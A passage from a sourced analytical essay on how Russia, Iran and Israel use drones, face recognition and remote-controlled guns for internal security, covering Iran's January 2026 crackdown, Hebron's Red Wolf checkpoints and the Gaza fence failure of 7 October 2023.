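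The lack of reported use is weak evidence of what the government would do in a crisis. Large unauthorised protests have been rare since 2022, so Rosgvardia has had few occasions to try anything new. Its ordinary crowd work still relies on people. In October 2026 a Rosgvardia colonel in the Moscow region told the Russian news service NSN (2026) that his staff guarded mass events such as football matches and concerts every day and never had to intervene roughly.

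Drones have created work for armed men inside Russia. Rosgvardia has formed mobile teams to shoot down Ukrainian drones, and its teams in the border region of Bryansk have destroyed more than 300 since October 2025, according to the local site go32.ru, citing the state news agency TASS. In October 2026 an armed drone hunter appeared on the roof of Lenin's mausoleum in Moscow, Zerkalo.az (2026) reported, and the state pays reservists well to guard refineries and other sites. Police drones would have to fly near people assigned to shoot drones down, which is another reason for commanders to wait.

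### If the war ended

Peace did not look close in late 2026. On 12 November Putin told American envoys that he would not soften his territorial demands (Daily Sabah, *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire*, 2026). Two weeks later a Russian deputy foreign minister said talks had not stopped but the next round had no date (Report, *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas*, 2026).

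A ceasefire would free up drones, factories and operators, but the army would probably still get priority for all three. In 2025 Russia created a permanent branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems, and the Estonian service expects the reform to produce around 190 battalions. The service believes Russia's weapons plans almost certainly prioritize unmanned systems, though the pace will depend on how long the war lasts and how it ends.

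The stockpile would be of limited use to the police because most of it would be cheap drones made to explode. A government that wanted to frighten a crowd without killing people would need different equipment. The factories matter more than the stockpile. The government's draft strategy aims for about 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. If military orders fell, manufacturers would look for other customers, and Rosgvardia would be an obvious one. Drones for surveillance or for dropping tear gas would be much simpler to make than the weapons they produce now.

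Drone operators would be the easiest part to transfer to internal security. One volunteer network, Project Archangel, has trained thousands of servicemen, reservists and civilians in courses lasting two to three months, and Putin already wants the police to hire veterans. A few hundred former drone pilots could give Rosgvardia a remotely operated force soon after a ceasefire, and commanders could vet each of them.

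Peace would also reduce the need for machines. The army would draw fewer recruits away from the police, and many men would be looking for work, so police vacancies might fall just as the drones became available. Much would depend on whether the Kremlin saw veterans as recruits or as a threat. Almost 40 percent of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they expected the veterans' return to damage law and order. Some veterans will know how to build and fly a $300 armed drone, and a government that feared them might prefer machines to hiring them as police.

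## Iran: drone surveillance and the killings of January 2026

Iran designed the attack drones that Russia now launches by the hundred, and Iranian police fly smaller drones over Iranian cities. Yet in January 2026, when the government faced its largest protests since the 1979 revolution, it sent men with shotguns, rifles and machine guns. No other candidate state has recently had both a large drone industry and an uprising on that scale.

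Much of the evidence comes from the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a team of investigators that the UN Human Rights Council set up in November 2022. Iran has never let the investigators into the country, and by March 2026 it had answered only 12 of their 44 requests for information. The Mission works from interviews, videos, satellite images and medical records.

### From a phone report to an impounded car

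In September 2022 Jina Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died in custody after the morality police arrested her for allegedly breaking Iran's hijab law, which requires women to cover their hair. Her death set off months of protest, and many women stopped covering their hair. In April 2024 the police began the Noor plan, which sent officers across the country to confront them.

The plan relied partly on a phone app called Nazer. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes how it works, based on a copy that investigators obtained. A user who sees an unveiled woman in a car enters the place, date, time and number plate. The system flags the car to the police and at once texts the registered owner, warning her that she has broken the hijab law and that police will impound the car if she ignores the message. An update in September 2024 extended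 the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport. Police and vetted citizens can use it, a member of the Mission said at a press conference covered in UN Geneva's *Iran protests* (2025).

So a person reports the car, software issues the warning, and a person takes the car away. This loosens the loyalty constraint a little. A patrol officer who sympathises with a woman can look the other way, but with Nazer, only one of the many people who pass her car has to report it, so the government doesn't need most of its enforcers to care about headscarves.

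In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras in public places and on main roads to identify unveiled women and text them warnings, though it is unclear how much of this is automated. The Mission found that the authorities used drones to check women's dress in Tehran and in the south in April 2024. That month, the Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran reportedly installed face-recognition software at its entrance gate to monitor women students. Recognising faces at a university gate is easy because few people pass through at a time and the university already has its students' photographs.

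As in Xinjiang, the technology came with more enforcers. Officials reported more than 97,500 public warnings over the Iranian New Year holiday in 2025, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). In October 2025 the head of a Tehran morality office announced volunteer squads with 80,000 trained members. That number may be exaggerated, but the office would have had less reason to exaggerate it if it had trusted its cameras.

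The government has also been reluctant to use all the powers it has prepared. A stricter hijab law, with prison terms of up to ten years, was due to take effect in December 2024, but the Supreme National Security Council suspended it, and the president had still not signed it in March 2026. State media have since shown women at pro-government rallies who were not fully observing the hijab rules, according to Arab News' *Iran’s supreme leader urges Guards-linked Basij volunteers to broaden social reach*. Politics seems to limit enforcement as much as technology does, since the government can probably find far more unveiled women than it dares to punish.

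### Drones at the window

The protests began on 28 December 2025, when merchants in Tehran closed their shops over inflation and the collapse of the currency. The protests soon turned against the government and spread to all 31 provinces. President Masoud Pezeshkian at first talked of listening to the protesters. On 3 January Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader, said that rioters must "be put in their place". The protests peaked on 8 January.

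Some people protested by shouting slogans from their windows at night. Stephen's *Drones, automation and speed*, a Gulf News article that relays CNN's reporting, describes a police video called "Identifiable Sounds", in which drones hover outside apartment blocks to find people chanting "death to the dictator". Security forces then put warning stickers on doors and arrested some residents.

The police made this video to frighten people, so it is better evidence of what they wanted Iranians to believe than of how often drones found anyone. In another video, an officer tells a man that "we received information" about chanting from his apartment, which could just as easily mean that a neighbour had called. The threat was still plausible, because a drone with an ordinary camera can see which window is open and who is standing at it. A caption claiming that everything was under surveillance would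 make people wonder whether chanting was worth the risk.

The Mission's March 2026 report does not mention drones in its account of the killings. Police used drones to find people, and men then went to their homes.

### What the blackout did

On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines across the country. Cutting communications takes far fewer people than clearing a street. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, told CNN that the shutdown was near-total and almost instantaneous.

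Millions went into the streets despite the blackout, according to the Mission, and credible reports indicated that the violence escalated sharply soon after the blackout began. With communications cut, people in one city did not know that security forces were shooting people in the next, and families could not find out who was alive.

A blackout may also help a ruler keep control of his own forces. In 1989 news of Xu Qinxian's refusal reached the students in Tiananmen Square at once. An Iranian officer who refused an order on the night of 8 January would have struggled to tell anybody outside his own unit, and officers elsewhere who were considering refusal could not have known about him. Nobody has shown that this affected the outcome, but stopping news of refusals from spreading is one of the easiest ways to prevent defection.

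The government also disrupted some of its own tools by blocking text messages. The block was still in place on 16 January, according to an Al Jazeera report quoted in the UK Home Office's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), so Nazer's warnings presumably could not reach car owners during that time. A government that thinks it must shut down mobile networks also weakens any surveillance that depends on them.

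Some Iranians got around the blackout with Starlink satellite internet terminals. One expert told CNN that the authorities were jamming Starlink with advanced equipment. Another told the BBC that the authorities had turned to confiscating terminals because the jamming had failed. Searching homes for terminals is another job that requires people.

The Mission counted the shutdown as lasting nearly five months, the longest nationwide shutdown on record, according to *UN* (2026), the Center for Human Rights in Iran's summary of the Mission's September report. The government seems to have restored some access during that period, because the Mission's March report also records a new shutdown on 28 February, when the war began.

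### The men who did the shooting

Four groups moved to the protest sites on the night of 8 January, according to the Mission:

- the special forces of the national police, known as FARAJA;
- the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, whose task is to protect the Islamic Republic;
- uniformed, armed members of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia;
- plainclothes agents.

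On 9 January the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses in Tehran and the nearby cities of Karaj and Fardis saw the forces fire on crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. One witness in Fardis saw them chase people into an alley and shoot them. Verified videos show members of the forces on motorcycles shooting at fleeing people. In September the Mission reported that armed men had also fired into crowds from rooftops.

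The commander of the FARAJA special forces, Mehdi Sharif Kazemi, said on 25 January that the police had used no firearms against protesters, only equipment such as water cannon, paintball guns and flashbangs. The reported eye injuries are hard to reconcile with his claim. The head of Farabi Hospital in Tehran reported that more than 700 people had come there with eye injuries in three days, and one source told the Mission that surgeons at a hospital in Isfahan had removed the eyes of about 450 protesters.

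The metal pellets also helped the authorities find people afterwards. Security forces watched hospitals, searched for the injured and arrested some patients, so many wounded people stayed away. After Iran's 2022 protests, the Mission had already described people blinded by pellets as "branded", because anyone could see what had happened to them. Shotgun wounds could identify protesters without software, whereas China's police used cameras and phone data to trace people after the protests of November 2022.

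### How many people died

The death toll is disputed. The government's figure came from the Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans, a state body, and the highest documented count at the end of January came from the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-registered group.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | Announced on 21 January; includes security forces |
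| HRANA, quoted by the UK Home Office | 6,221 | Confirmed by 28 January; another 17,091 deaths under investigation |
| Rights organisation quoted by the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran | over 7,000 | Estimate in the March report; includes at least 200 members of the security forces |
| Estimates summarised by the UK Home Office | about 12,000 to 20,000 | Mostly protesters, by mid-January |

The government described only 690 of the 3,117 people in its death toll as rioters. That breakdown deserves little trust, because the authorities pressed some families to declare that "terrorists" had killed their relatives, or that the dead had belonged to the Basij. In September the Mission said it had strong grounds to believe that the real toll was significantly higher than the official one, but could not give a number.

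Amnesty International has not given one either. Its lead Iran researcher, Raha Bahreini, told AFP in a November interview carried by The New Arab that there was "no doubt that thousands were massacred in less than 48 hours".

The 7,000 figure is a better minimum than the government's. The estimates of up to 20,000 could be right, since many of HRANA's open cases may prove to be deaths, but the blackout makes these estimates hard to check. UA.News' *Iran's leader Khamenei calls for involving all Iranians in Basij* repeats a Jerusalem Post claim of about 50,000 deaths in two days, with no explanation of how anyone counted them.

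### Why a drone manufacturer sent people

Iran makes its best-known attack drone, the Shahed-136, in large numbers. It does not publish its output, but it launched about 170 drones at Israel in a single night in April 2024. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports that the Revolutionary Guards have also claimed to use AI in drones and in missiles that can lock on to moving targets. However, sanctions restrict Iran's access to advanced chips.

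The simplest reason not to use drones like the Shahed on protesters is that they are bombs, and would also have killed loyal residents and the government's own men. The crowds gathered in more than 200 cities, near shops, mosques and homes, and plainclothes agents moved among them.

Smaller drones that drop grenades or tear gas would have suited the task better, and Iran surely has the experience to make them. But each one needs an operator nearby, or a reliable link to one far away, and someone to change its battery. The government would have needed trained crews in every province before the protests began. It already had the Basij, which has units in mosques, universities and offices, and had deployed it at home during the war with Israel in June 2025. Matthew Levitt, a counterterrorism expert at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, told CNN that mobilisation on this scale had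 taken weeks in earlier uprisings but now happened almost instantly.

Much of the work that followed the shooting was also unsuited to machines. A human rights organisation estimated that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February. Security forces had to detain and question them, search hospitals, and stop families from holding public funerals.

Deniability may have mattered as well. A government can blame terrorists for shootings, since a rifle could belong to anyone, but few people would believe that protesters had flown military drones over their own march. Rulers may also want enforcers to share the guilt, because a Basij member who shot into a crowd has good reason to fear what would happen to him if the government fell. Replacing him with a drone would remove that advantage. There is no direct evidence that Iranian leaders considered either point.

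These reasons would matter less if the government had doubted that its men would shoot, but it does not seem to have doubted them enough to look for a substitute.

### Did units defect, or foreigners fill the gaps?

During the crackdown, claims circulated that units had refused to fire and that the government had brought in fighters from abroad. If units did refuse, the need for loyal forces was becoming a tighter constraint on the government. If it did bring in foreign fighters, it was doing what Bahrain did in 2011.

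Neither claim has good support. The four groups the Mission names are all Iranian, and its March report records no unit refusing orders or changing sides. This is only weak evidence against the claims, because the Mission could not enter Iran, the blackout hid most of what happened, and a UN hiring freeze left the Mission with about a fifth of its staff for several months. Individual soldiers or policemen may well have refused orders, and foreign militiamen may have helped in places that no witness has described.

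The protests shrank within days, and observers recorded only one between 14 and 28 January, according to the UK Home Office. Any refusals were too few or too scattered to stop the security forces from killing people in every province. If foreigners came, there is no sign the government depended on them.

The choice of forces may help to explain this. The Mission's list leaves out the regular army, which relies heavily on conscripts. Conscripts are more likely to have friends and relatives in the crowd. The Guards and the Basij were created to defend the Islamic Republic from enemies at home and abroad, and the Basij recruits people who share its ideology. Iran's government has spent decades selecting loyal enforcers, so it has less need to replace them with machines.

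### War and the police

Israel had attacked Iran's apparatus of repression before the protests. In June 2025 it bombed Evin prison in Tehran, saying it was attacking "suppression bodies". Iran put the death toll at about 80, including people visiting relatives, and the Mission later found the attack was a war crime.

The war that Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026, which soon spread to the Gulf states, did much more damage to Iran's leadership. The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran confirms in its *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) that airstrikes also killed Mohammad Pakpour, who commanded the Guards. The Basij lost its commander, Gholamreza Soleimani, and Hossein Taeb, a former head of the Guards' intelligence organisation, replaced him in August.

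Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since he succeeded his father, and communicates in writing. In a message for National Police Week in October 2026, he accused the United States and Israel of deliberately targeting police commanders and officers, and claimed that this had not stopped the police from doing their work. He had an interest in saying so, and it is unclear how many police and Basij members the strikes killed or how many of their bases they destroyed.

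Still, the security forces were clearly functioning after the April ceasefire. Bahreini described pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns patrolling the streets in November, and said that the authorities had executed at least 39 people over the January protests. Protests had resumed on a small scale. *Iran's new AI surveillance network raises fears of crackdown* (Vilches Arguello, 2026), from a strongly anti-government outlet, puts them at roughly 80 a month since the ceasefire. Even if that is right, they were much less frequent than in January, when monitors recorded 70 protests on 2 January alone.

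In the same October message, Khamenei called for stronger police personnel, equipment and technology, and in particular for "the purposeful use of artificial intelligence in data analysis". He asked for software to help officers and did not propose replacing them. The request fits what Iran can probably manage under sanctions, because analysing camera footage or phone records takes much less advanced computing than building a robot that can control a crowd.

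A month later, in his message for Basij Week, he urged the militia to draw on supporters who are not formal members and to work towards making "every Iranian, a Basiji". The government has also been running Janfada, a programme that asks volunteers to register for training to help defend the country. Like Russia, Iran has responded to wartime losses mainly by enlarging the force.

### A platform for 80,000 mosques

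On 23 November 2026 Pezeshkian spoke at the launch of a scheme for running neighbourhood services through mosques. According to *Pres. Pezeshkian*, a report by the pro-government AhlulBayt News Agency, the scheme is meant to connect residents, local groups and government agencies so that they can deliver healthcare, education and financial help. Pezeshkian said the country's 80,000 mosques could help with this. The report does not mention AI.

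Vilches Arguello, citing state media, describes an AI tool that maps a neighbourhood's resources, identifies influential local people and coordinates services through mosques and the Basij. The outlet's hostility to the Iranian government is a reason for caution about its account of how the tool will be used, but Taeb's own statements give some grounds for concern. According to the same article, he called for "neighborhood-based intelligence coverage" before the launch and said the most important task was to identify the enemy's network before it could act.

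If Iran's roughly 90 million people were divided equally among its mosques, each mosque would cover about 1,100, close to the 1,000 or so in a Chinese grid unit. In both systems, people who live or work in a neighbourhood collect information that a camera would miss, and software makes that information easier to search and combine. A Basij volunteer who delivers food to a family may learn who has lost a job, whose son was in prison and whom the neighbours listen to.

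That information would help both a welfare office and a security service looking for the next protest's organisers. No evidence has yet emerged that the Basij has used the platform to arrest anyone, but by late November the platform had been running for only a few days. Arrests or SIM card disconnections based on what volunteers had entered at the mosque would be an early sign that it had become an intelligence tool.

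## Israel: remote-controlled guns and face recognition in the occupied territories

Iran had drones but still sent men to shoot protesters. Israel also makes armed drones, and it uses machines in all three tasks of internal security. Its cameras recognise faces, its software advises soldiers whom to stop, and its soldiers fire tear gas from remotely operated guns. It uses these systems mainly on Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which it captured in 1967 along with the Gaza Strip. Palestinians in the West Bank live under military orders and cannot vote in Israeli elections, while Israeli settlers there live under Israeli civil law and can vote.

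### How a face becomes a decision

Hebron, in the southern West Bank, has the best-documented system. A 1997 agreement left part of the city, known as H2, under Israeli military control. About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live there, according to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023). The UN's humanitarian office counted 21 permanently staffed checkpoints in H2 in 2019. Six of them had turnstiles, metal detectors and face recognition.

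The army's database, Wolf Pack, is meant to hold a profile of every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, addresses, relatives, permits, number plates and whether Israel wants to arrest them. A soldier who stopped someone used to phone an operations room, where an operator looked up the person's record and said whether to arrest them or let them pass. People often waited a very long time.

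By 2020, soldiers in Hebron were using Blue Wolf, a phone app that brings up a person's record when a soldier photographs their face, so soldiers no longer had to call for it. One sergeant testified that the app can also give the soldier an option to detain, arrest or release the person. Commanders gave prizes to the units that photographed the most Palestinians, and the highest weekly total seems to have been more than 1,000.

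Residents and soldiers described a third system, Red Wolf, at Hebron's checkpoints in 2022. It works in four steps:

1. A person enters the checkpoint and stops in front of cameras, which photograph their face.
2. Software compares the face with its records, which probably include those in Wolf Pack.
3. A screen shows the soldier the match and a colour.
4. The soldier lets the person out through the exit turnstile, or holds them.

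Green means let the person go, yellow means stop them for questioning and red means arrest them, according to Infinity Compliance's *Facial recognition powers 'automated apartheid' in Israel*, a repost of a news article about Amnesty's findings. A commander who served in Hebron said regular passers-by were already "lit green" before they showed him any identification.

If the software finds no match, it adds the face to its records without the person's consent. The soldier can attach an identity number to the photograph so that the software recognises the person next time. One battalion held a competition for entering the most names. Soldiers may also turn away people whom the software does not recognise. A resident named Eyad told Amnesty that soldiers could simply say a man was not in the database and stop him from going home.

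Five people told Amnesty they suspected that face recognition determined who could pass, and Amnesty concluded that the software could be making some decisions without a human. The soldiers' testimony supports a weaker conclusion, that the software recommends and a soldier acts. Even so, the recommendation probably changes what soldiers do. Two activists said residents used to rely on soldiers who were uninterested, only vaguely recognised them or showed some lenience. A lenient soldier now has to ignore a colour on a screen, and his superiors might be able to find out that he did. Like Iran's Nazer app, the software makes it harder for sympathetic enforcers to be lenient.

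The systems also created work for soldiers, who entered Palestinian homes at night to photograph and register families they did not suspect of anything. A video from September 2021 shows soldiers lining up a family, including children, for photographs after a general had ordered an end to such raids.

The army justified Hebron's cameras by saying that soldiers could identify people and respond to incidents faster and at lower cost. It answered Amnesty's findings by saying it carried out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. Amnesty's research was one-sided. It did not approach Israeli officials during the research, for fear of leaks, and sent them a letter only about two weeks before publication. Its military testimony came through Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans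 who oppose the occupation. But several soldiers independently described the same systems, and the army acknowledged in an instructional video that Blue Wolf exists.

Amnesty says the systems help maintain apartheid because they hold data only on Palestinians and because settlers in H2 do not have to use the checkpoints. The UN's special rapporteur on the occupied territories also concluded in 2022 that Israel's rule there met the standard of evidence for apartheid. Israel rejects the charge.

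### Cameras in the Old City

In East Jerusalem the police, not the army, run the cameras. They set up Mabat 2000, a video network in the Old City, around 2000. By 2022 about 400 cameras there sent live pictures to a police control centre around the clock. Amnesty's researchers estimated that they passed one or two cameras every five metres walking through the area.

In 2015 a police commander claimed that the system identified people 95 percent of the time. The plan to add face recognition and automatic alerts for people on watch lists dates from 2017, so his figure is weak evidence of how accurate the face recognition is. Amnesty could not establish who supplies the software. It found cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision and the Dutch company TKH Security, and many of these cameras can support face recognition.

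Palestinians once forced Israel to remove metal detectors and cameras from a holy site. In July 2017, after attackers killed two police officers, Israel put metal detectors at the entrances to the al-Aqsa mosque compound. Worshippers refused to walk through them and held a sit-in outside. On 25 July Israel replaced the detectors with smart cameras, but the sit-in continued until the authorities removed those too, two days later. Most Palestinians in East Jerusalem hold residency instead of citizenship and cannot vote in national elections, so protest was one of the few kinds of pressure they had. The protest cleared the compound's entrances, but Israel later put more cameras at Damascus Gate, where many of the protests used to begin.

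### Who fires the turrets

In 2022 the army mounted two gun turrets on a guard tower above al-Aroub, a crowded refugee camp in the southern West Bank. It also put remotely operated guns at a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians*. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes the system.

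Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, told the Associated Press that a person chooses the target and the ammunition (*Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, Los Angeles Times, 2022). The turret can lock onto a particular part of the target's body. After the soldier presses a button, the software accounts for distance, wind and movement before firing. Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old who lives below the tower, told Euronews (2022) that a soldier presses "a button or something and it fires by itself".

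A soldier operates the turret remotely and decides whether to shoot and at whom. Software aims the gun and controls exactly when it fires. A soldier who disagrees with an order can still decline to press the button, but he is in a tower, where his commander may find it easier to check on him than in a street full of gas. The army told the Associated Press that the technology improves supervision of its soldiers, protects them, allows them to aim at less sensitive parts of the body and reduces the risk of hitting bystanders.

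The army described the system as a test. Residents said it fired without warning and had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas, so people kept their doors and windows shut. Abu Hishesh described almost nightly clashes in which soldiers stormed the camp while the gun fired gas up and down the hill. The turrets assisted soldiers, who still had to enter the camp.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works at a Washington think tank, said that automated systems might reduce violence because they have no emotions and shoot more accurately. He also thought that, without international rules, such systems would eventually use deadly force. That step would probably need little new engineering, since Smart Shooter's main business is making ordinary small arms more accurate. Dror Sadot of the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem pointed out that sponge bullets can already kill, and said Israel was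 using technology to control civilians.

In 2022 the army declined to say whether it would install more turrets in the West Bank, and their number in 2026 is uncertain. Its largest recent operation there relied on soldiers because tower-mounted guns could not have done the job. From January 2025 troops moved into the refugee camps at Jenin and Tulkarm and drove out tens of thousands of residents.

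### Tear gas from drones

Israeli forces also dropped tear gas from drones during the weekly Palestinian protests at the Gaza fence in 2018, and police did so over the al-Aqsa compound in April 2022. A pilot flies the drone above the crowd and releases the canisters. The drone can reach people behind a barricade or far from any tower, while its pilot stays out of range of stones. But the gas drifts, so it also affects medics, journalists and bystanders, and the drone cannot arrest anybody or hold a line.

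Israel relied on riflemen rather than drones at the Gaza fence in 2018. A UN commission of inquiry counted 189 Palestinians killed at the demonstrations between the end of March and the end of that year, 183 of them by live ammunition. It found reasonable grounds to believe that snipers had knowingly shot children, medics and journalists. Israel rejected the findings and said that its troops were defending the border against attackers who used the crowds as cover. The riflemen obeyed orders, so Israel had little need for drones to guard against defection.

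### The guns on the Gaza fence

Israel made its boldest attempt to replace soldiers on the same fence. It had withdrawn its troops and settlers from inside Gaza in 2005, but still controlled the airspace, the coast and most of the land border. The fence therefore served both to defend against Hamas, the armed group that ran Gaza, and to enclose a territory that Israel controlled from outside.

At Nahal Oz, a base beside the fence, soldiers watched video screens day and night in a windowless room. From there they could operate a camera and a machine gun on a post a couple of miles away, according to NPR's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016). In December 2021 Israel finished a new barrier with radar, sensors, remote-controlled weapons and an underground concrete wall to stop tunnels. The barrier cost $1.1 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate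 Hamas*. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* reports that the army reduced the units along the border and put cameras and other electronics in their place.

A remotely operated gun needs a camera, a communications link, power and an operator. On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked almost all of these at once. Snipers shot the cameras, drones dropped explosives on communications towers and gun stations, and rockets sent the soldiers at the screens running for shelter before gunmen overran their bases. *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*, the Times of Israel article that gives this account, draws on anonymous officials and soldiers who survived. Three observation balloons could have provided a second view of the border, but they had stopped working weeks earlier and the army had put off repairs until after the holidays.

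The army later counted about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. The Gaza Division had a little more than 700 soldiers, according to Al Jazeera's *What Has The Report Into Israeli Military Failures On October 7 Said*, so the attackers outnumbered them nearly eight to one. At Nahal Oz the watchtowers were empty and their machine guns were locked in storage. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that army procedure let about half the combat soldiers go home at weekends. The attackers killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians.

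The drones' contribution is less certain. A source told Israel Hayom (2025) that Hamas's suicide drones did no significant damage to the defences along the fence, though the source may have meant only drones that explode on impact, not those that dropped explosives. The Middle East Institute notes that some of the evidence for drone strikes on gun stations comes from footage Hamas released. A smaller role for the drones would mean that the snipers, the rockets and the storming of the bases did more of the damage. Either way, knocking out a few control rooms and exposed links was enough to disable guns along a whole border.

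The machines were only one cause of the disaster. Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas did not want a war, and border guards did not act on a warning that morning. The army had also moved troops from the Gaza border to the West Bank. The West Bank already had face recognition and, in two places, remote-controlled guns, but raids, checkpoints and settlements there still needed soldiers.

### What happens when the machines stop

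The ruler in the first section's invented example needed 50,000 enforcers to hold his capital, but cut their number to 30,000 after buying machines. If an attack disabled those machines, he would be 20,000 enforcers short and could lose the city even if no enforcer defected.

Avner Barnea, a former senior officer in the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told Globes that remote gun stations cost millions but stand where everybody can see them. He thinks that planners trusted the fence so much that they considered half a battalion on standby enough, and that nobody asked what would happen if the technology failed. Eviatar Matania, the first head of Israel's national cyber directorate, said commanders should assume such systems will fail and should keep backups. The army and the Shin Bet have said their intelligence failed because they relied on technology at the expense of people.

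Protesters rarely have snipers or rockets, so a government facing only unarmed crowds could probably rely more on fixed guns and cameras. But the drones that Hamas used were easy to buy online, and protesters could block a camera with paint. A government could make its machines harder to disable by spreading them out and moving them, and it could keep soldiers in reserve. A reserve costs money and leaves the loyalty constraint largely in place, because the ruler would depend on those soldiers when the machines failed.

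### More robots after 2023

The army responded to the failure partly by greatly expanding its robot programme. In February 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered the creation of a robotics corps as one of the lessons of the attack, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), citing Israel's Channel 12. Robots now go into dangerous buildings, tunnels and roads ahead of soldiers, unlike the guns on the fence, which replaced soldiers the army had sent elsewhere.

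The Iron Beast is an old armoured personnel carrier that the army has rebuilt to carry supplies or explosives and clear routes by remote control. Channel 12 reports that one workshop converted 40 vehicles last year and expects to convert 65 this year. Operators can now drive a robotic bulldozer from tens of kilometres away, up from three to five, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Inside the IDF push to deploy smarter, faster robots across the frontlines*. In November 2026 the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva described a robotics unit that can demolish buildings, search enemy territory and kill from kilometres behind the front. Robots "don't have mothers opening doors to hear that their son was killed," an officer told The Jerusalem Post, giving the army's main reason for using them.

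Reports conflict on how autonomous these vehicles are. The New Arab's *Israeli army unveils new robotic system for attacks on southern Lebanon*, citing the Israeli newspaper Maariv, says personnel carriers and bulldozers there can work remotely or autonomously. An earlier AFP report, carried in TRT World's *How Israel's robotic bulldozers power a remote-controlled occupation in Gaza and beyond*, says people operate such machines and later versions might be autonomous. Perhaps the newer vehicles can drive themselves along a route while a person controls anything dangerous. In one demonstration, a person at an arms fair in Alabama operated a bulldozer in central Israel. A ruler could use such a link to keep his operators far from any crowd.

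These are weapons of war, but in Gaza the distinction between war and internal security has blurred. Since the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops have held the part of the territory behind a boundary called the yellow line. Halabi and Ben Kimon (2026) report in *Gaza's 'yellow line' moves west into city neighborhood* that in July 2026 photographs showed Israeli concrete barriers near Salah al-Din Road, and residents said the restricted zone was pushing further into Gaza City.

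A remote-controlled gun on a tower can shoot anyone who crosses the ceasefire line in Gaza, but it cannot arrest them. Field commanders said in June that the army had told troops near the line to use arrest procedures instead of lethal fire, which one called the start of a slippery slope. The army denied that it had changed the rules, according to Green Shaulov (2026), in *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*. If the commanders are right, the gentler policy needs more soldiers near the line, so an army that wants to keep its soldiers out of danger has a reason to prefer the harsher one.

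### Does the missing vote explain it?

An activist in Hebron told Amnesty, "We don't vote for who uses it." Israel's treatment of its own citizens somewhat supports the idea that having a vote matters. In 2023 very large crowds of Israelis protested for months against a government plan to weaken the courts. Police used water cannon, horses and stun grenades, but no remotely operated turret is known to have fired on them. When the government had the Shin Bet track citizens' phones to trace Covid infections in 2020, the Supreme Court required a law authorizing the tracking, and in 2021 it restricted the practice.

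But the two groups differ in more than their voting rights. Young men in al-Aroub threw firebombs at soldiers, and Palestinians in Hebron had stabbed soldiers and settlers, so the army had a security reason for the turrets that it did not have in Tel Aviv. The same problem arises with the other democracies that the Associated Press named as users of remote-controlled guns, the United States in Iraq and South Korea on its border with the North. The people facing those guns could not vote for the government that used them, but many were also armed enemies.

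Palestinians' lack of a vote in Israeli elections seems to explain the surveillance better than it explains the guns. Red Wolf scans Palestinians in H2 whether or not anyone suspects them. Settlers there have also attacked their neighbours, but they use other roads and the system holds no data on them. A system designed only around the risk of violence would presumably include some settlers. Israeli voters would probably not tolerate a similar checkpoint outside their own homes for long, and they could vote against a politician who proposed one.

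The Israeli case suggests that a democracy can quickly automate security control over people who cannot vote it out, because their lack of a vote removes an obstacle, but only if it also has the industry, the money and a conflict that makes the machines seem necessary. How far the law restrains police machines used on a democracy's own citizens is a separate question.

### What another government could copy

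The equipment would be the easiest part to copy. Smart Shooter has contracts with dozens of militaries. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* reports that Saar Koursh, who used to run the company that built the Gaza fence, often called Gaza his "showroom". That was before Hamas breached the fence in 2023, which probably made it a less persuasive advertisement, though this may not matter to buyers who are more worried about crowds than armies.

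The checkpoints would be harder for another government to copy. Red Wolf works because a small population has to pass through a few turnstiles to reach work, school or a doctor, and because Israel already runs a registry and issues more than 100 kinds of permit to Palestinians. A government could build something similar around one rebellious town or region, as China has done in Xinjiang. It could hardly make ten million people in its capital queue in front of cameras without badly damaging the economy.

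Israel's soldiers also differ from the enforcers most dictators worry about, because they belong to a different national community from the people they control, as Bahrain's Pakistani police did. In 2002 several hundred reservists signed a letter saying they would no longer serve in the occupied territories, but the army replaced them and carried on. It wants machines mainly to save soldiers' lives and get more out of each soldier, so its experience does not show whether remote operators would fire on compatriots.

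Much of what outsiders know about Wolf Pack, Blue Wolf and Red Wolf comes from soldiers who used them and later described them to Breaking the Silence. A dictator might still notice that an occupation with fewer soldiers would have fewer people who could refuse an order or tell the public about it afterwards.

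## The United States and Europe: what the law allows police machines to do

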